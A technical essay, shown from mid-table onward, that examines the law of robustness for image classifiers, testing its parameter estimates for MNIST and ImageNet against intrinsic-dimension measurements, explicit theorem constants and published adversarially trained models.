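|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour distances (Pope and colleagues) | 7 to 13 | 26 to 43 | 4.2 × 10^5 to 7.8 × 10^5 |
| Distances and angles (Huang and colleagues) | 14 to 20, two digits | 21 to 59, two classes | 8.5 × 10^5 to 1.2 × 10^6 |
| Diffusion model (*Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis*) | 66 to 120 | not estimated | 4.0 × 10^6 to 7.2 × 10^6 |

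Even for a single digit, the estimated dimension depends heavily on the method. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) applied eight methods to the digit 1. Seven gave values between 7.9 and 15.4, and the eighth gave 84.7.

### Why the number of directions may be the wrong number

Even a perfect count of directions might not give the right d for the law of robustness. The theorem's factor of d comes from isoperimetry, which requires smooth functions to stay close to their averages. How far they stray depends on the size of the variation as well as the number of directions.

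On a sphere of radius 1 in m dimensions, a function with Lipschitz constant L typically varies by about L/√m. On a sphere of radius r, distances scale by r, so the variation is about Lr/√m, the same as on a sphere of radius 1 in m/r² dimensions. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a tight cluster of images would therefore behave as if it had a larger dimension. For example, a cluster with 12 directions and radius 0.5 would count as 48-dimensional.

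Nearest-neighbour estimators cannot detect this, because halving every distance leaves the ratios T_k/T_j unchanged. Ong and colleagues consider this independence from scale a key property of any dimension estimator, but here it discards information that the theorem depends on. The correction also depends on how smooth a fit we want. Images in the small cluster are half as far apart, so the fit must be twice as steep between two with different labels. If we allow that steepness by setting L = 2, the requirement nd/L² becomes 48n/4 = 12n, the same as before the correction.

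Uneven variation has the opposite effect. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, proved that for Gaussian data and Euclidean distance, concentration depends on the spread in the widest direction. If the widest of 100 directions accounts for a tenth of the total variance, as overall brightness did in the earlier example, the effective dimension for the theorem is 1/0.1 = 10, although a perfect count of directions would give 100. A diffusion-based estimate counts small variations the same as large ones, so it could be much too high.

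Bubeck and Sellke also prove that the law holds with the dimension of a surface in place of d if the surface is curved strongly enough everywhere, as a sphere of radius 1 is. A long, nearly flat sheet fails this condition because a smooth function can rise steadily from one end to the other. A small patch of the sheet looks just like a small patch of a sphere, so counting directions locally cannot show whether a surface meets the condition.

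A better measure of dimension would be based on the smooth functions themselves. *An axiomatic approach to intrinsic dimension of a dataset* (2007) links dimension to how much such functions vary over the data, and *Intrinsic Dimension of Geometric Data Sets* (2018) computes a dimension for several real datasets from functions with Lipschitz constant 1. The estimates of 10 for MNIST and 40 for ImageNet do not come from such measures.

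### The MNIST capacity experiment

Bubeck and Sellke tested the formula nd against an earlier experiment on network size. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained convolutional networks of increasing size on MNIST. The smallest had two convolutional layers, with 2 and 4 filters (sets of shared weights), followed by a layer of 64 hidden units. After each convolutional layer, the network kept only the largest value in every 2 × 2 block. The experimenters made larger networks by repeatedly doubling the number of filters and hidden units.

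The attacker could change every pixel by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. The main attack, projected gradient descent, starts from a random point within this range. It then takes 40 steps, each moving every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that increases the network's error. If a step leaves the permitted range, the attack moves the image back to the nearest permitted point. The experimenters used the resulting images for adversarial training.

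Small networks trained this way assigned the same digit to every image, which gives an accuracy of about 10 per cent, although they could learn to classify unaltered images well. Bubeck and Sellke read from the published plot that robust accuracy jumped from about 10 to about 90 per cent near 2 × 10^5 parameters, and reached about 95 per cent near 3 × 10^6.

The second figure depends on the strength of the attack. Mądry and colleagues also tested a network with 32 and 64 filters and 1,024 hidden units, 16 times as wide as the smallest one. It classified 93.2 per cent of the test images correctly when the attacker used one run of 40 steps, but 89.3 per cent when the attacker used 100 steps and 20 starting points.

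We can check the parameter counts from the layer sizes. If the convolutions preserve the size of the image, two rounds of 2 × 2 pooling reduce it from 28 × 28 to 7 × 7. At four times the original width, the network has 16 filters in its second layer and 256 hidden units, so there are 7 × 7 × 16 × 256 = 200,704 connections between them. At 16 times the original width, there are 3.2 million. These connections make up nearly all of the parameters.

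Each doubling of the width roughly quadruples the number of parameters, so the experiment locates the jump only approximately. The next network below the one with 2 × 10^5 parameters had about 5 × 10^4, so the smallest size at which training succeeds could lie anywhere between the two.

### Comparing the predictions

| Prediction or observation | Parameters | Parameters per training image |
|---|---|---|
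| One equation per image | 6 × 10^4 | 1 |
| One equation per image and class | 6 × 10^5 | 10 |
| nd, with d from 15 to 150 | 9 × 10^5 to 9 × 10^6 | 15 to 150 |
| nd, with d = 784 pixels | 4.7 × 10^7 | 784 |
| Observed jump to about 90% robust accuracy | 2 × 10^5 | about 3 |
| Observed rise to about 95% robust accuracy | 3 × 10^6 | 50 |

Bubeck and Sellke conclude that nd is far from perfect but much more accurate than the counting rule. They put the counting rule's prediction on the order of 10^4 and nd between 10^6 and 10^7. The unrounded figures support this conclusion less well. The jump comes at about three parameters per image, so the counting rule is too low by a factor of about 3, while the smallest value of nd in the table is too high by a factor of 4.5. If training already succeeds somewhat above 5 × 10^4 parameters, the counting rule is almost exactly right.

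The formula fits better if we use the later rise to 95 per cent, which comes at 50 times the counting rule's figure, within the range for nd. One reason to prefer this point is that the law applies only to models that fit below the noise level, which Bubeck and Sellke put at an error of a couple of per cent for MNIST. An error under attack of 10 per cent, or even 5 per cent, is above that level, so they say the relevant number of parameters might be larger than 3 × 10^6.

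Counting one equation per image and class also gives a figure within the observed range, without assuming smoothness. MNIST has ten classes and a nearest-neighbour dimension of slightly over 10, so the two explanations make nearly the same prediction. Training on only two of the digits would distinguish them. The count per image and class would fall from ten parameters per image to two, while nd would still give about ten.

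Bubeck and Sellke already knew the experimental result when they chose the range of 15 to 150 for d, so the range is also not an independent prediction. It starts above the estimate of slightly over 10 that they cite. With the values of 7 to 13 from Pope and colleagues, nd would be 4.2 × 10^5 to 7.8 × 10^5, which is closer to the jump but too low for the rise to 95 per cent. The later diffusion-based estimates support the upper part of the range, but a tenfold range is easy to match when the observations span a factor of 15.

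The noise level could change the prediction by another factor of ten. If 2 per cent of two-class labels are flipped, an exact fit with L = 1 requires only about 0.08nd parameters, so the range becomes 7 × 10^4 to 7 × 10^5. The jump falls within this range, and the counting rule's figure is just below the range. The comparison with nd omits this factor and the theorem's unknown constants and logarithms.

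### What the experiment measured

Bubeck and Sellke acknowledge that the law and the experiment concern different quantities. The law relates the training error to the Lipschitz constant, while Mądry and colleagues measured accuracy on adversarially altered test images. To connect them, Bubeck and Sellke assume that a model with a small error on such images also has a small training error and a small Lipschitz constant.

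The failure of the small networks is also weak evidence that no small robust network exists. Suppose every pixel is either black (0) or white (1). The attack can raise a 0 to at most 0.3 and lower a 1 to no less than 0.7. If the network subtracts 0.3 from each value, divides by 0.4, and clips to between 0 and 1, it recovers the original image exactly. Two filters in the first layer are enough for this, because the same weights apply to every pixel. Any network that classifies black-and-white digits correctly could therefore resist this attack with a few extra parameters. Real MNIST digits have some grey pixels, mostly along the edges of strokes, so the protection would be incomplete. Still, training may have failed to find robust solutions that small networks could represent.

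Borji (2022), in *Overparametrization improves robustness against adversarial attacks*, repeated part of the experiment on MNIST and two other datasets, using 26 convolutional networks of about 10^4 to 10^6 parameters. The average of ordinary and robust accuracy rose with network size and then levelled off, although some large networks were less robust than smaller ones. Some of the rise came from better ordinary accuracy, since the trend weakened when Borji divided by ordinary accuracy. Borji trained these networks only on unaltered images, so the results do not show how large a network must be for adversarial training to succeed.

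The attack also limits the change to each pixel, while the law uses Euclidean distance. A Euclidean radius that covers every permitted change would be 28 × 0.3 = 8.4, but that radius would also let an attacker turn 70 black pixels white, enough to draw a new stroke. Bubeck and Sellke believe that some version of the law holds for per-pixel changes too.

A version with the same factor d cannot hold for all data that satisfy isoperimetry. A counterexample is a set of 60,000 random images whose pixel values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. For a fixed set of 40 pixels, any two images almost certainly differ by at least 0.25 in at least one of those pixels. We can place a bump around each image that depends only on those pixels and falls from 1 to 0 over a per-pixel distance of 0.125. The bumps do not overlap, so a function that multiplies each bump by its image's label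 and adds the results can fit any labels, and its output changes by at most 8 times the largest change to any pixel. This function has 60,000 × 41, or about 2.5 million, parameters, whether the images have 784 pixels or a million.

Real images also show little concentration under per-pixel changes. Prescott and colleagues searched for flat cuts through the space of images that separate off a small share of a dataset and leave few other images within the attacker's reach of that share. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, they found a cut for which the share and the images within reach of it made up less than 7 per cent of the dataset. Concentration alone would therefore allow a robust accuracy above 93 per cent. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) had already found that models trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 fell far short of such limits in most settings. If smooth functions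 can vary this much from image to image, the argument that gives the factor d does not directly apply to the attack in the MNIST experiment.

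## Working out the estimate for ImageNet

Bubeck and Sellke compared nd with an existing experiment for MNIST, but for ImageNet they used it to predict the size of models that nobody had trained. They called the discussion "highly speculative in nature", and the ImageNet prediction depends on a value of d that they do not state.

### The arithmetic of the 2021 estimate

Bubeck and Sellke start with 1.4 × 10^7 images of size roughly 2 × 10^5. An image of 256 × 256 pixels in three colours has 196,608 values, and the usual 224 × 224 version has 150,528. If every value counted as a dimension, nd would be 2.8 × 10^12. They estimate that the effective dimension is a couple of orders of magnitude smaller than the image size. Dividing by 100 gives d = 2,000, so

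nd = 1.4 × 10^7 × 2,000 = 2.8 × 10^10.

"A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry" concludes that a good robust model for ImageNet would need at least 10^10 to 10^11 parameters. Dividing the ends of this range by n, the number of training images (about 1.4 × 10^7), gives implied values of about 700 and 7,000 for the dimension d. These are 280 and 28 times smaller, respectively, than the raw image dimension of 2 × 10^5.

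In a Twitter thread announcing the result, Bubeck (2021) gave only the upper figure, predicting that ImageNet needs "at least 100 billion parameters" for good robustness guarantees. This minimum is ten times the paper's lower figure and requires d to be at least 7,000. Bubeck introduced the prediction with "if you squint hard enough" and described the interpretation of the law as fairly speculative. When a reader asked whether the steepest slope is the correct notion of adversarial robustness, Bubeck said no, but called it a natural and tractable substitute.

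### Is 2,000 a reasonable dimension?

Bubeck and Sellke also cite a nearest-neighbour estimate of about 40 for ImageNet's dimension. With d = 40, nd is 5.6 × 10^8, which is within the range of 10^8 to 10^9 parameters they give for existing robust models. The predicted shortage of parameters therefore depends on using a dimension about 50 times larger, and they do not explain the difference.

The range chosen for MNIST, 15 to 150, leads to two different estimates for ImageNet, depending on how it is scaled. It is 1.5 to 15 times the nearest-neighbour estimate of about 10 for MNIST. The same multiples of ImageNet's nearest-neighbour estimate, 40, give 60 to 600, or 8.4 × 10^8 to 8.4 × 10^9 parameters. The range is also 2 to 19 per cent of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image. The same percentages of 2 × 10^5, the corresponding figure for ImageNet, give about 3,800 to 38,000, or 5 × 10^10 to 5 ×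 10^11 parameters. The published range lies between these two results.

Newer measurements support the lower values. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured the participation ratio of natural images. This is the square of the images' total variance divided by the sum of the squared variances along each principal direction. Twenty directions with equal variance give a ratio of 20, but if one direction holds half the variance, the ratio is at most 4. For photographs of a single kind of object or scene, the ratio was about 20. A nearest-neighbour method gave about 45 for photographs of scenes, and Salvatore and colleagues treat that figure as a lower bound.

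They also started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until a standard ImageNet network assigned the image to a chosen class with high confidence. The set of such images had more than 130,000 dimensions out of 150,528. This dimension is a property of the trained classifier, so it is not the d in the law of robustness, which describes the distribution of the training images.

The participation ratio also limits the dimension that can be obtained from isoperimetry. If the ratio is 20, at least one direction must hold 5 per cent or more of the variance, because otherwise the sum of the squared shares would be too small. The test used in the earlier brightness example then gives a d/c of at most 80, so nd/c for all of ImageNet is at most 1.1 × 10^9.

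The value could be higher if the photographs form many tight clusters, but fitting different labels within such clusters takes a steeper function, which cancels the gain. If each cluster also has a participation ratio of 20, reaching d/c = 2,000 requires clusters about a fifth as wide as the whole collection. Allowing L = 5 to fit different labels within them divides the required number of parameters by 25, which brings it back to 80n.

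### How far the answer moves

The number of images, n, is also uncertain. Bubeck and Sellke used the full collection, but most robust models train on ImageNet-1K, for which ImageNet lists 1,281,167 training images. The table gives the product of n and d for both choices of n and three values of d, along with results from the two versions of the counting rule. Belkin and colleagues published the figure of about 10^9 for one equation per image and class. The other figures are calculated here for comparison.

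| Assumption | All of ImageNet, n = 1.4 × 10^7 | ImageNet-1K, n = 1.28 × 10^6 |
|---|---|---|
| One equation per image | 1.4 × 10^7 | 1.3 × 10^6 |
| One equation per image and class, with 1,000 classes | 1.4 × 10^10 | 1.3 × 10^9 |
| nd, d = 40 | 5.6 × 10^8 | 5.1 × 10^7 |
| nd, d = 2,000 | 2.8 × 10^10 | 2.6 × 10^9 |
| nd, d = 150,528 | 2.1 × 10^12 | 1.9 × 10^11 |

The largest value of nd is about 40,000 times the smallest. The choice of d accounts for a factor of 3,800 and the choice of n for a factor of 11. The survey *Adversarial Training* (2024) lists a robust model with about 10^9 parameters, so robust models have already reached both values for d = 40.

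The law concerns the examples a model fits, so the smaller n is the right one for a model trained on ImageNet-1K. The 2021 estimate implies dimensions of 700 to 7,000, which makes nd about 9 × 10^8 to 9 × 10^9. The biggest robust models of 2021 had at least as many parameters as the lower end of this range, so part of the gap that Bubeck and Sellke described comes from counting images that most of those models did not train on.

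Training usually shows the network randomly cropped and mirrored versions of each photograph, and adversarial training alters the images again. These copies don't justify increasing n, because the proof relies on independent noise in the labels, and a hundred crops of one mislabelled photograph all have the same wrong label.

The estimate in the row for 150,528 values is an upper limit that depends on the image format. Enlarging every image to 448 × 448 pixels would quadruple the estimate to 7.7 × 10^11 for ImageNet-1K, although the enlarged images would contain no new information about the labels.

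Counting one equation per image and class gives the same number as nd with d = 1,000, which is within the range that the 2021 estimate implies. As with MNIST, a jump in robust accuracy at about 10^9 parameters would therefore not show whether smoothness or the number of classes caused it. Belkin and colleagues noted that many ImageNet networks at the time had fewer than 10^9 parameters. They concluded that classical theory, in which a model too small to fit all the training data can still overfit as it grows, was the better guide for such networks.

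### What the theorem proves with its constants

All these values of nd leave out constants and logarithms. Bubeck and Sellke's main theorem contains constants that they do not specify, so it gives no number for ImageNet. Peter proved a version with explicit constants:

Lip(f) ≥ (ε/2^9) √(nd/(cA)), where A = p log(48WJ/ε) + log(16/δ).

Here W measures the range of the parameters, J is the sensitivity of the output to them, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. A is therefore the parameter count times a logarithmic factor, plus a small term. Peter does not apply the theorem to ImageNet, so the figures below are new calculations.

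The bound requires the Lipschitz constant to be at least 1 only if A is at most ε²nd/(2^18 c). The most favourable margin is ε = 1, which corresponds to coin-flip labels and an exact fit. With c = 1 and nd = 2.8 × 10^10, A can be at most 2.8 × 10^10/262,144, or about 107,000. The theorem therefore does not rule out a smooth fit to all of ImageNet by a model with more than about 10^5 parameters. If the logarithmic factor is 22, as it is for 32-digit parameters, this limit falls to about 4,900 parameters.

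The theorem does not support the larger figure for any dimension d up to the number of pixel values, 150,528. Its constant, 2^18, exceeds that maximum, so the theorem does not show that a smooth fit needs more than one parameter per image. For a model with 10^9 parameters and d = 2,000, ignoring logarithmic factors, it proves only that the Lipschitz constant is at least about 0.01, but any fit to mixed labels needs a Lipschitz constant of order 1.

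A smaller margin weakens the result further. If 3.3 per cent of two-class labels are wrong and the model fits them all, ε is 0.128, and the limit on A drops from 107,000 to about 1,700. Peter's theorem also requires nε² to be at least 2^12 log(16/δ), which is about 30,000 for δ = 0.01. For ImageNet-1K with this margin, nε² is about 21,000, so the theorem does not apply at that confidence level.

Peter also gives a constant for the minimum size of a model that fits noisy data, however steep the model is. When A is at most nε²/1,024, a fit that is below the noise level by ε almost never exists. For all of ImageNet with ε = 1, this applies to every model with A up to about 13,700. At L = 1, the Lipschitz bound excludes additional models only if d/c exceeds 2^18/2^10 = 256. It excludes no additional models at d = 40 or at d = 80, the limit from the participation ratio.

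Constants also limit how many components the data mixture can have under the theorem. The paper's condition includes a factor of 10^4, so with ε = 1 and δ = 0.01 it allows only about 120 components for all of ImageNet, fewer than the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K. With ε = 0.128, it allows two. Bubeck's thread gives a much higher limit of about n/log n, which would be roughly 850,000 components.

These constants are so large because the proofs trade accuracy for simplicity, and Peter did not try to optimise them. One step shows that a fixed smooth function fits the noise with probability at most e^(−11A), although e^(−A) would be enough to cover every function on the grid. Using this slack replaces 2^18 with 22,528 and raises the limit on A from 107,000 to 1.2 million, with no other change to the proof. The argument also bounds the chance of a correlation of ε/16 between the function and the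 noise, although a fit requires about ε/2. Since the parameter requirement depends on the square of the correlation, this loses another factor of 64.

For Gaussian inputs, coin-flip labels and an exact fit, we can avoid most of the waste. The chance that a fixed function with Lipschitz constant 1 fits all n labels is then at most about exp(−nd/2), and p 32-bit parameters can represent at most about exp(22p) functions. The classifier therefore needs at least about nd/44 parameters, which is 6 × 10^8 for nd = 2.8 × 10^10. Photographs are not Gaussian, so this is not a minimum for ImageNet. But it suggests that the true constant is much closer to 1 than 2^18 is, and that accounting for the parameters' precision could still reduce the estimate from 2.8 × 10^10 to a size that robust models had reached by 2021.

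Other versions of the law do not give a better figure, because Shmalo's bound for two-layer networks and the bound for classifiers in *The Price of Robustness* both contain unspecified constants.

The estimate of 10^10 to 10^11 parameters is therefore a scaling argument. Under the theorem's assumptions, doubling the number of images or the dimension doubles the parameters needed for the same slope, ignoring logarithms. The theorem does not establish where that growth starts, so it does not prove that ImageNet needs at least 10^10 parameters.

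### What nd parameters can achieve

The bump-function construction gives an upper bound on the number of parameters needed for a smooth fit. It fits n well-separated points in d dimensions with n(d + 1) parameters, which is 2.1 × 10^12 for all of ImageNet at d = 150,528 values per image. Shmalo's ReLU version, with two hidden units per image, uses about 2 × n × d parameters, or 4.2 × 10^12.

The same construction needs only 2.8 × 10^10 parameters if 2,000 numbers are enough to locate each photograph without bringing different photographs closer together. This condition holds if the photographs lie in a flat 2,000-dimensional subspace, because a fixed projection then preserves every distance. If they lie on a curved surface, the model may need extra layers to compute the 2,000 coordinates. Those layers add parameters and can make the function steeper.

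For idealised data, nd parameters are enough for a smooth fit. The minimum proved using Peter's constants is about 260,000 times smaller, before accounting for logarithmic factors. Real photographs may not meet the separation conditions, and the construction would be useless on the new images in the standard test.

### Reporting an estimate

Because the result depends so heavily on its inputs, anyone reporting such an estimate should state them in full:

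1. **Sample size.** Name the training set and count each independently labelled image once. For a model trained on ImageNet-1K, n is 1.28 million.
2. **Dimension.** Give a range for d and the method behind it, and state that the calculation assumes isoperimetry. For arbitrary bounded data, the bound in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* supports only a requirement of order n.
3. **Robustness target.** State the norm, the perturbation radius, and whether the target covers training images or new ones. The bounds of Kim and colleagues show how strongly the requirement can change with the radius. For the law of robustness, give the Lipschitz constant and the scale of the inputs. The earlier calculation for changes of 4/255 per pixel allowed L to be about 18, assuming independent pixel values. This lowers the ImageNet-1K figure for d = 150,528 from 1.9 × 10^11 to about 5.7 × 10^8.
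4. **Noise.** State how much of the label variation the image cannot predict, and how far below that level the model fits.
5. **Result.** Calculate (ε/σ)²nd/L² at both ends of the range for d, and state that the answer omits constants and logarithms.

For ImageNet-1K, with d between 40 and 2,000 and L = 1 for images scaled to a typical length of 1, fitting coin-flip labels exactly requires an estimated 5.1 × 10^7 to 2.6 × 10^9 parameters. If the noise is instead 3.3 per cent flipped labels in a two-class task, the estimate falls to between 6.5 × 10^6 and 3.3 × 10^8.

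## Comparing the estimate with robust models trained on ImageNet and larger datasets

Robust image classifiers have grown since 2021, so we can compare the estimates for ImageNet with trained models. One model with about 10^9 parameters, a tenth of the lower end of Bubeck and Sellke's range, labels 71.0 per cent of test images correctly under attack. Larger models are usually more robust, but better training methods and larger datasets explain more of the improvement than size does. We can't tell from this comparison whether the estimate is right, because the law of robustness sets a minimum only for models that fit the noise in their training labels, and the most robust models probably don't fit it.

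### Models with up to 200 million parameters

Most published results come from AutoAttack, which runs four attacks on each image and counts the image as correct only if all four fail. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, applies it to 5,000 ImageNet validation images and lets each pixel value change by up to 4/255, the usual radius.

The models trained for robustness in 2020 were small and not very robust. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) lists a convolutional network with 25 million parameters that scored 33.2 per cent and a wider one with 69 million that scored 38.1 per cent.

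Singh and colleagues then showed how much a model can improve without getting larger. ConvNeXt-T, a more recent convolutional network with 28.6 million parameters, scored 37.1 per cent after basic adversarial training. Starting from the weights of an ordinary trained classifier raised this to 41.6 per cent. Adding heavy augmentation, which distorts and mixes the training images, raised it to 46.5 per cent, and making six times as many passes through the data raised it to 48.6 per cent. With changes to the first layers and a stronger training attack, the network reached 50.2 per cent, more than an earlier model with 3.6 times as many parameters.

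The table shows three model families from the same paper. Models within each family differ in little except size, so we can compare them to see its effect. XCiT and ViT are transformers, which divide an image into patches and compare them with one another. All the ConvNeXt and ViT models in the table have the modified first layers.

| Family | Passes through ImageNet-1K | Parameters (millions) | Robust accuracy (%) |
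|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT | 110 | 26, 46, 104 | 41.8, 45.2, 47.6 |
| ConvNeXt | 50 | 29, 50, 89 | 47.5, 52.4, 54.4 |
| ViT | 50 | 23, 40, 87 | 44.0, 48.8, 52.6 |

Robust accuracy rises by 6 to 9 points when model size increases three- to fourfold, or about 10 to 15 points per tenfold increase. No family shows a jump like the one from 10 to 90 per cent in the MNIST experiment. The trend also does not visibly change as the families pass 5.1 × 10^7 parameters, the value of nd for ImageNet-1K at d = 40.

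Across models from different research groups, size is a much weaker guide to robustness. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists 21 robust ImageNet models with 23 to 198 million parameters, all tested on the same 1,000 images. Three of them use Swin-B, a transformer with 88 million parameters, and score 38.8, 53.1 and 57.7 per cent. The 19-point gap between the lowest and highest of these scores comes entirely from differences in training. By comparison, the largest ConvNeXt model in the list scores only 10.4 points higher than the smallest, with seven times as many parameters.

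### A billion parameters and a billion images

Adversarial training can take 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training because every step of the attack requires another pass through the network. This helps to explain why robust models stayed small. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) put the largest earlier models at about 200 million parameters, near the bottom of the range of 10^8 to 10^9 that Bubeck and Sellke gave for robust models in 2021.

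Wang and colleagues reduced the computation needed for training with a two-stage method called AdvXL. The first stage is long but needs less computation per image. It uses a one-step attack and shrinks the images from 224 × 224 to 112 × 112 pixels, so a transformer has a quarter as many patches to process. The second stage is short and uses full-size images and a three-step attack.

Wang and colleagues tested this two-stage training on ViT-B, a transformer with 87 million parameters. Training on small images first cut the computation by three quarters and lowered robust accuracy from 54.5 to 52.5 per cent. Without the second stage, robust accuracy was only 39.3 per cent. Using a three-step attack in the first stage also gave 52.5 per cent, so the weaker attack used there did not reduce robust accuracy. All the figures they used to compare training choices, including these, come from a 20-step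 projected gradient descent attack, which is weaker than AutoAttack.

The savings allowed Wang and colleagues to train on images from the web, which come with captions instead of class labels. For these images, they used part of CLIP, a system that learns to match images with text. A fixed text network converts each caption into a list of numbers. The image network learns to produce a similar list for the matching image and different lists for the others, while the attack alters the image to weaken the match. To classify a photograph, the model compares the photograph's list with the lists for the class names.

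The datasets ranged from ImageNet-1K, with 1.28 million images, to DataComp-1B, with roughly 1.3 billion. The largest model, ViT-g/14, has 1.013 billion parameters. The first stage of its training processed 5.12 billion images at 84 × 84 pixels, or about four passes through DataComp-1B. It then trained on 38.4 million images at 224 × 224 and 6.4 million at 336 × 336. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 71.0 per cent. The previous record was 59.6 per cent, held by Swin-L, a transformer with 197 million parameters. Training ViT-g/14 took about 12 times as much computation as training Swin-L.

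### Separating size from data

ViT-g/14 had five times as many parameters as Swin-L and was trained on a thousand times as many images, so we can't tell from the record alone whether model size or data mattered more. Wang and colleagues also trained smaller models under different conditions. The table lists one sequence of their results, from ViT-B trained on ImageNet-1K to ViT-H trained on DataComp-1B. ViT-L has about 304 million parameters and ViT-H about 632 million. ImageNet-21K contains about 13 million images.

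| Change | Robust accuracy (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B to ViT-L, both on ImageNet-1K | 52.5 to 54.7 | 2.2 |
| ViT-L from ImageNet-1K to ImageNet-21K, same training length | 54.7 to 56.1 | 1.4 |
| ViT-L trained three times as long on ImageNet-21K | 56.1 to 58.3 | 2.2 |
| ViT-L to ViT-H, both on ImageNet-21K | 58.3 to 60.5 | 2.2 |
| ViT-H from ImageNet-21K to DataComp-1B, 6.5 times as long | 60.5 to 68.2 | 7.7 |

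The two increases in size account for 4.4 of the 15.7 points, and data and training length account for the other 11.3. This division depends partly on the order of the steps, because size and data interact. Moving from ViT-L to ViT-H gained only 0.2 points on ImageNet-1K, compared with 2.2 on ImageNet-21K. The steps to ViT-H also used a stronger attack in the first stage and, on ImageNet-21K, smaller images, so they do not fully isolate the effect of size.

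Robust accuracy rose by only 0.2 points from ViT-L, which has about 237 parameters per ImageNet-1K image, to ViT-H, which has about 493. If the dimension d were 2,000 and a shortage of parameters were the main obstacle, we would expect robust accuracy to keep rising until a model had about 2,000 parameters per image. The true dimension could be much lower than 2,000, or the training images could have provided too little information about new images for extra parameters to help. Wang and colleagues favour the second explanation, and the larger gain on ImageNet-21K supports it.

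On the largest dataset, ViT-H and ViT-g/14 had the same training schedule and scored 69.8 and 71.0 per cent under AutoAttack. If ViT-H has 632 million parameters, accuracy rises by about 6 points per tenfold increase in size. The comparison table in the AdvXL paper lists ViT-H with 304 million parameters, which is probably a mistake because that is the usual size of ViT-L. With that number, the increase would be only about 2 points. Both rates are below the 10 to 15 points for the smaller XCiT, ConvNeXt and ViT models trained on ImageNet-1K, although one pair of models is not enough to establish a trend.

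CLIP-style training can also produce a robust classifier without ImageNet labels. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a ViT-H image network adversarially on DataComp-1B from the start, using three image sizes and progressively stronger attacks. Their model, ΔCLIP, scored 60.0 per cent under per-pixel changes of 4/255. The best earlier CLIP model in their comparison, which others had made robust by further training on ImageNet, scored 42.5 per cent. That model was also smaller, so the gain does not measure the effect of size or training method alone.

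The same group then connected ΔCLIP to a language model and trained the combined system adversarially to answer questions about images. Such systems have billions of parameters, but most of those parameters process text. The systems also produce sentences instead of one of 1,000 labels, so their size is not directly comparable with the estimate for an ImageNet classifier.

Image models can be much larger when they don't need to be robust. Wang, Li and colleagues cite one with 22 billion parameters, which is within the range that Bubeck and Sellke predicted. It is therefore possible to build a network of the predicted size, but adversarial training would multiply the compute needed to train it.

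### The leaderboard in 2026

RobustBench's ImageNet leaderboard gives a misleading picture of progress since 2024. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared every adversarially trained model on RobustBench with ordinary models. The ImageNet leaderboard had 30 robust models, none newer than 2024. The best, a Swin-L whose developers had modified its internal values after training, scored 62.12 per cent. That is almost 9 points below the published result for AdvXL's best model, ViT-g/14, so the leaderboard Bunzel used cannot have included that model. Of the 30 models, 29 used no extra training data, so the leaderboard mostly shows what is possible with ImageNet-1K alone.

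The robust models were also less accurate on unaltered images, averaging 8.5 points below the same architectures after normal training. The best ordinary model in Bunzel's comparison reached 91.0 per cent on ImageNet, while ViT-g/14 reached 83.9 per cent. Too few parameters could cause this loss, but so could too few training images or an imperfect training method.

### Other measures of robustness

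Model size mattered more for robustness than training data in a comparison of models that mostly had no adversarial training. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 image models with about 20 million to 2.9 billion parameters, trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The attacks included colour changes, geometric patterns laid over the image, inserted objects and artistic versions of the subject. They did not use the model's internal values or search within a small radius for the worst change. The paper measured the attack success rate, which is the share of images a model classified correctly before the alteration that it got wrong afterwards.

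Large models tend to train on large datasets, so Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both effects together:

attack success rate = 137.67 − 0.46 log₁₀(images) − 12.53 log₁₀(parameters).

By this formula, ten times as many parameters lower the rate by 12.5 percentage points, and ten times as many images lower it by less than half a point. The formula gives about 20 per cent for DINOv2-G, which has 1.14 billion parameters and was trained on 142 million images, but the measured rate was 10.3 per cent. Its training dataset was carefully selected, and the formula has no term for data quality. Differences in architecture and training method could also affect the coefficients, because the researchers compared existing models rather than varying one factor at a time.

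This result is consistent with the AdvXL comparison because the two concern different attacks. A model may learn to ignore a pattern of coloured shapes and still fail when an attacker searches for the most harmful change of 4/255 per pixel. The ordinary CLIP model in the *Double Visual Defense* comparison scored 76.6 per cent on unaltered ImageNet images and zero under that attack.

Robust accuracy may also have a ceiling that adding parameters cannot raise. Zimmerli and colleagues summarise a 2024 study in which Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with large amounts of synthetic data. Robust accuracy rose with both model size and dataset size but was heading for a plateau near 90 per cent, partly because some altered images also fool people, so the original label is no longer clearly correct. An estimate of the parameters needed for robustness should therefore not assume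 a target of 100 per cent.

### Parameters per training image

The next table compares four of these models with nd at d = 2,000, the value implied by the middle of the 2021 estimate. All robust accuracies come from AutoAttack.

| Model | Parameters p | Training images n | p/n | nd, d = 2,000 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T (Singh and colleagues) | 2.9 × 10^7 | 1.28 × 10^6 | 22 | 2.6 × 10^9 | 50.2% |
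| ConvNeXt-B (Singh and colleagues) | 8.9 × 10^7 | 1.28 × 10^6 | 69 | 2.6 × 10^9 | 56.3% |
| Swin-L, the record before AdvXL | 2.0 × 10^8 | 1.28 × 10^6 | 154 | 2.6 × 10^9 | 59.6% |
| ViT-g/14, trained with AdvXL | 1.0 × 10^9 | 1.3 × 10^9 | 0.8 | 2.6 × 10^12 | 71.0% |

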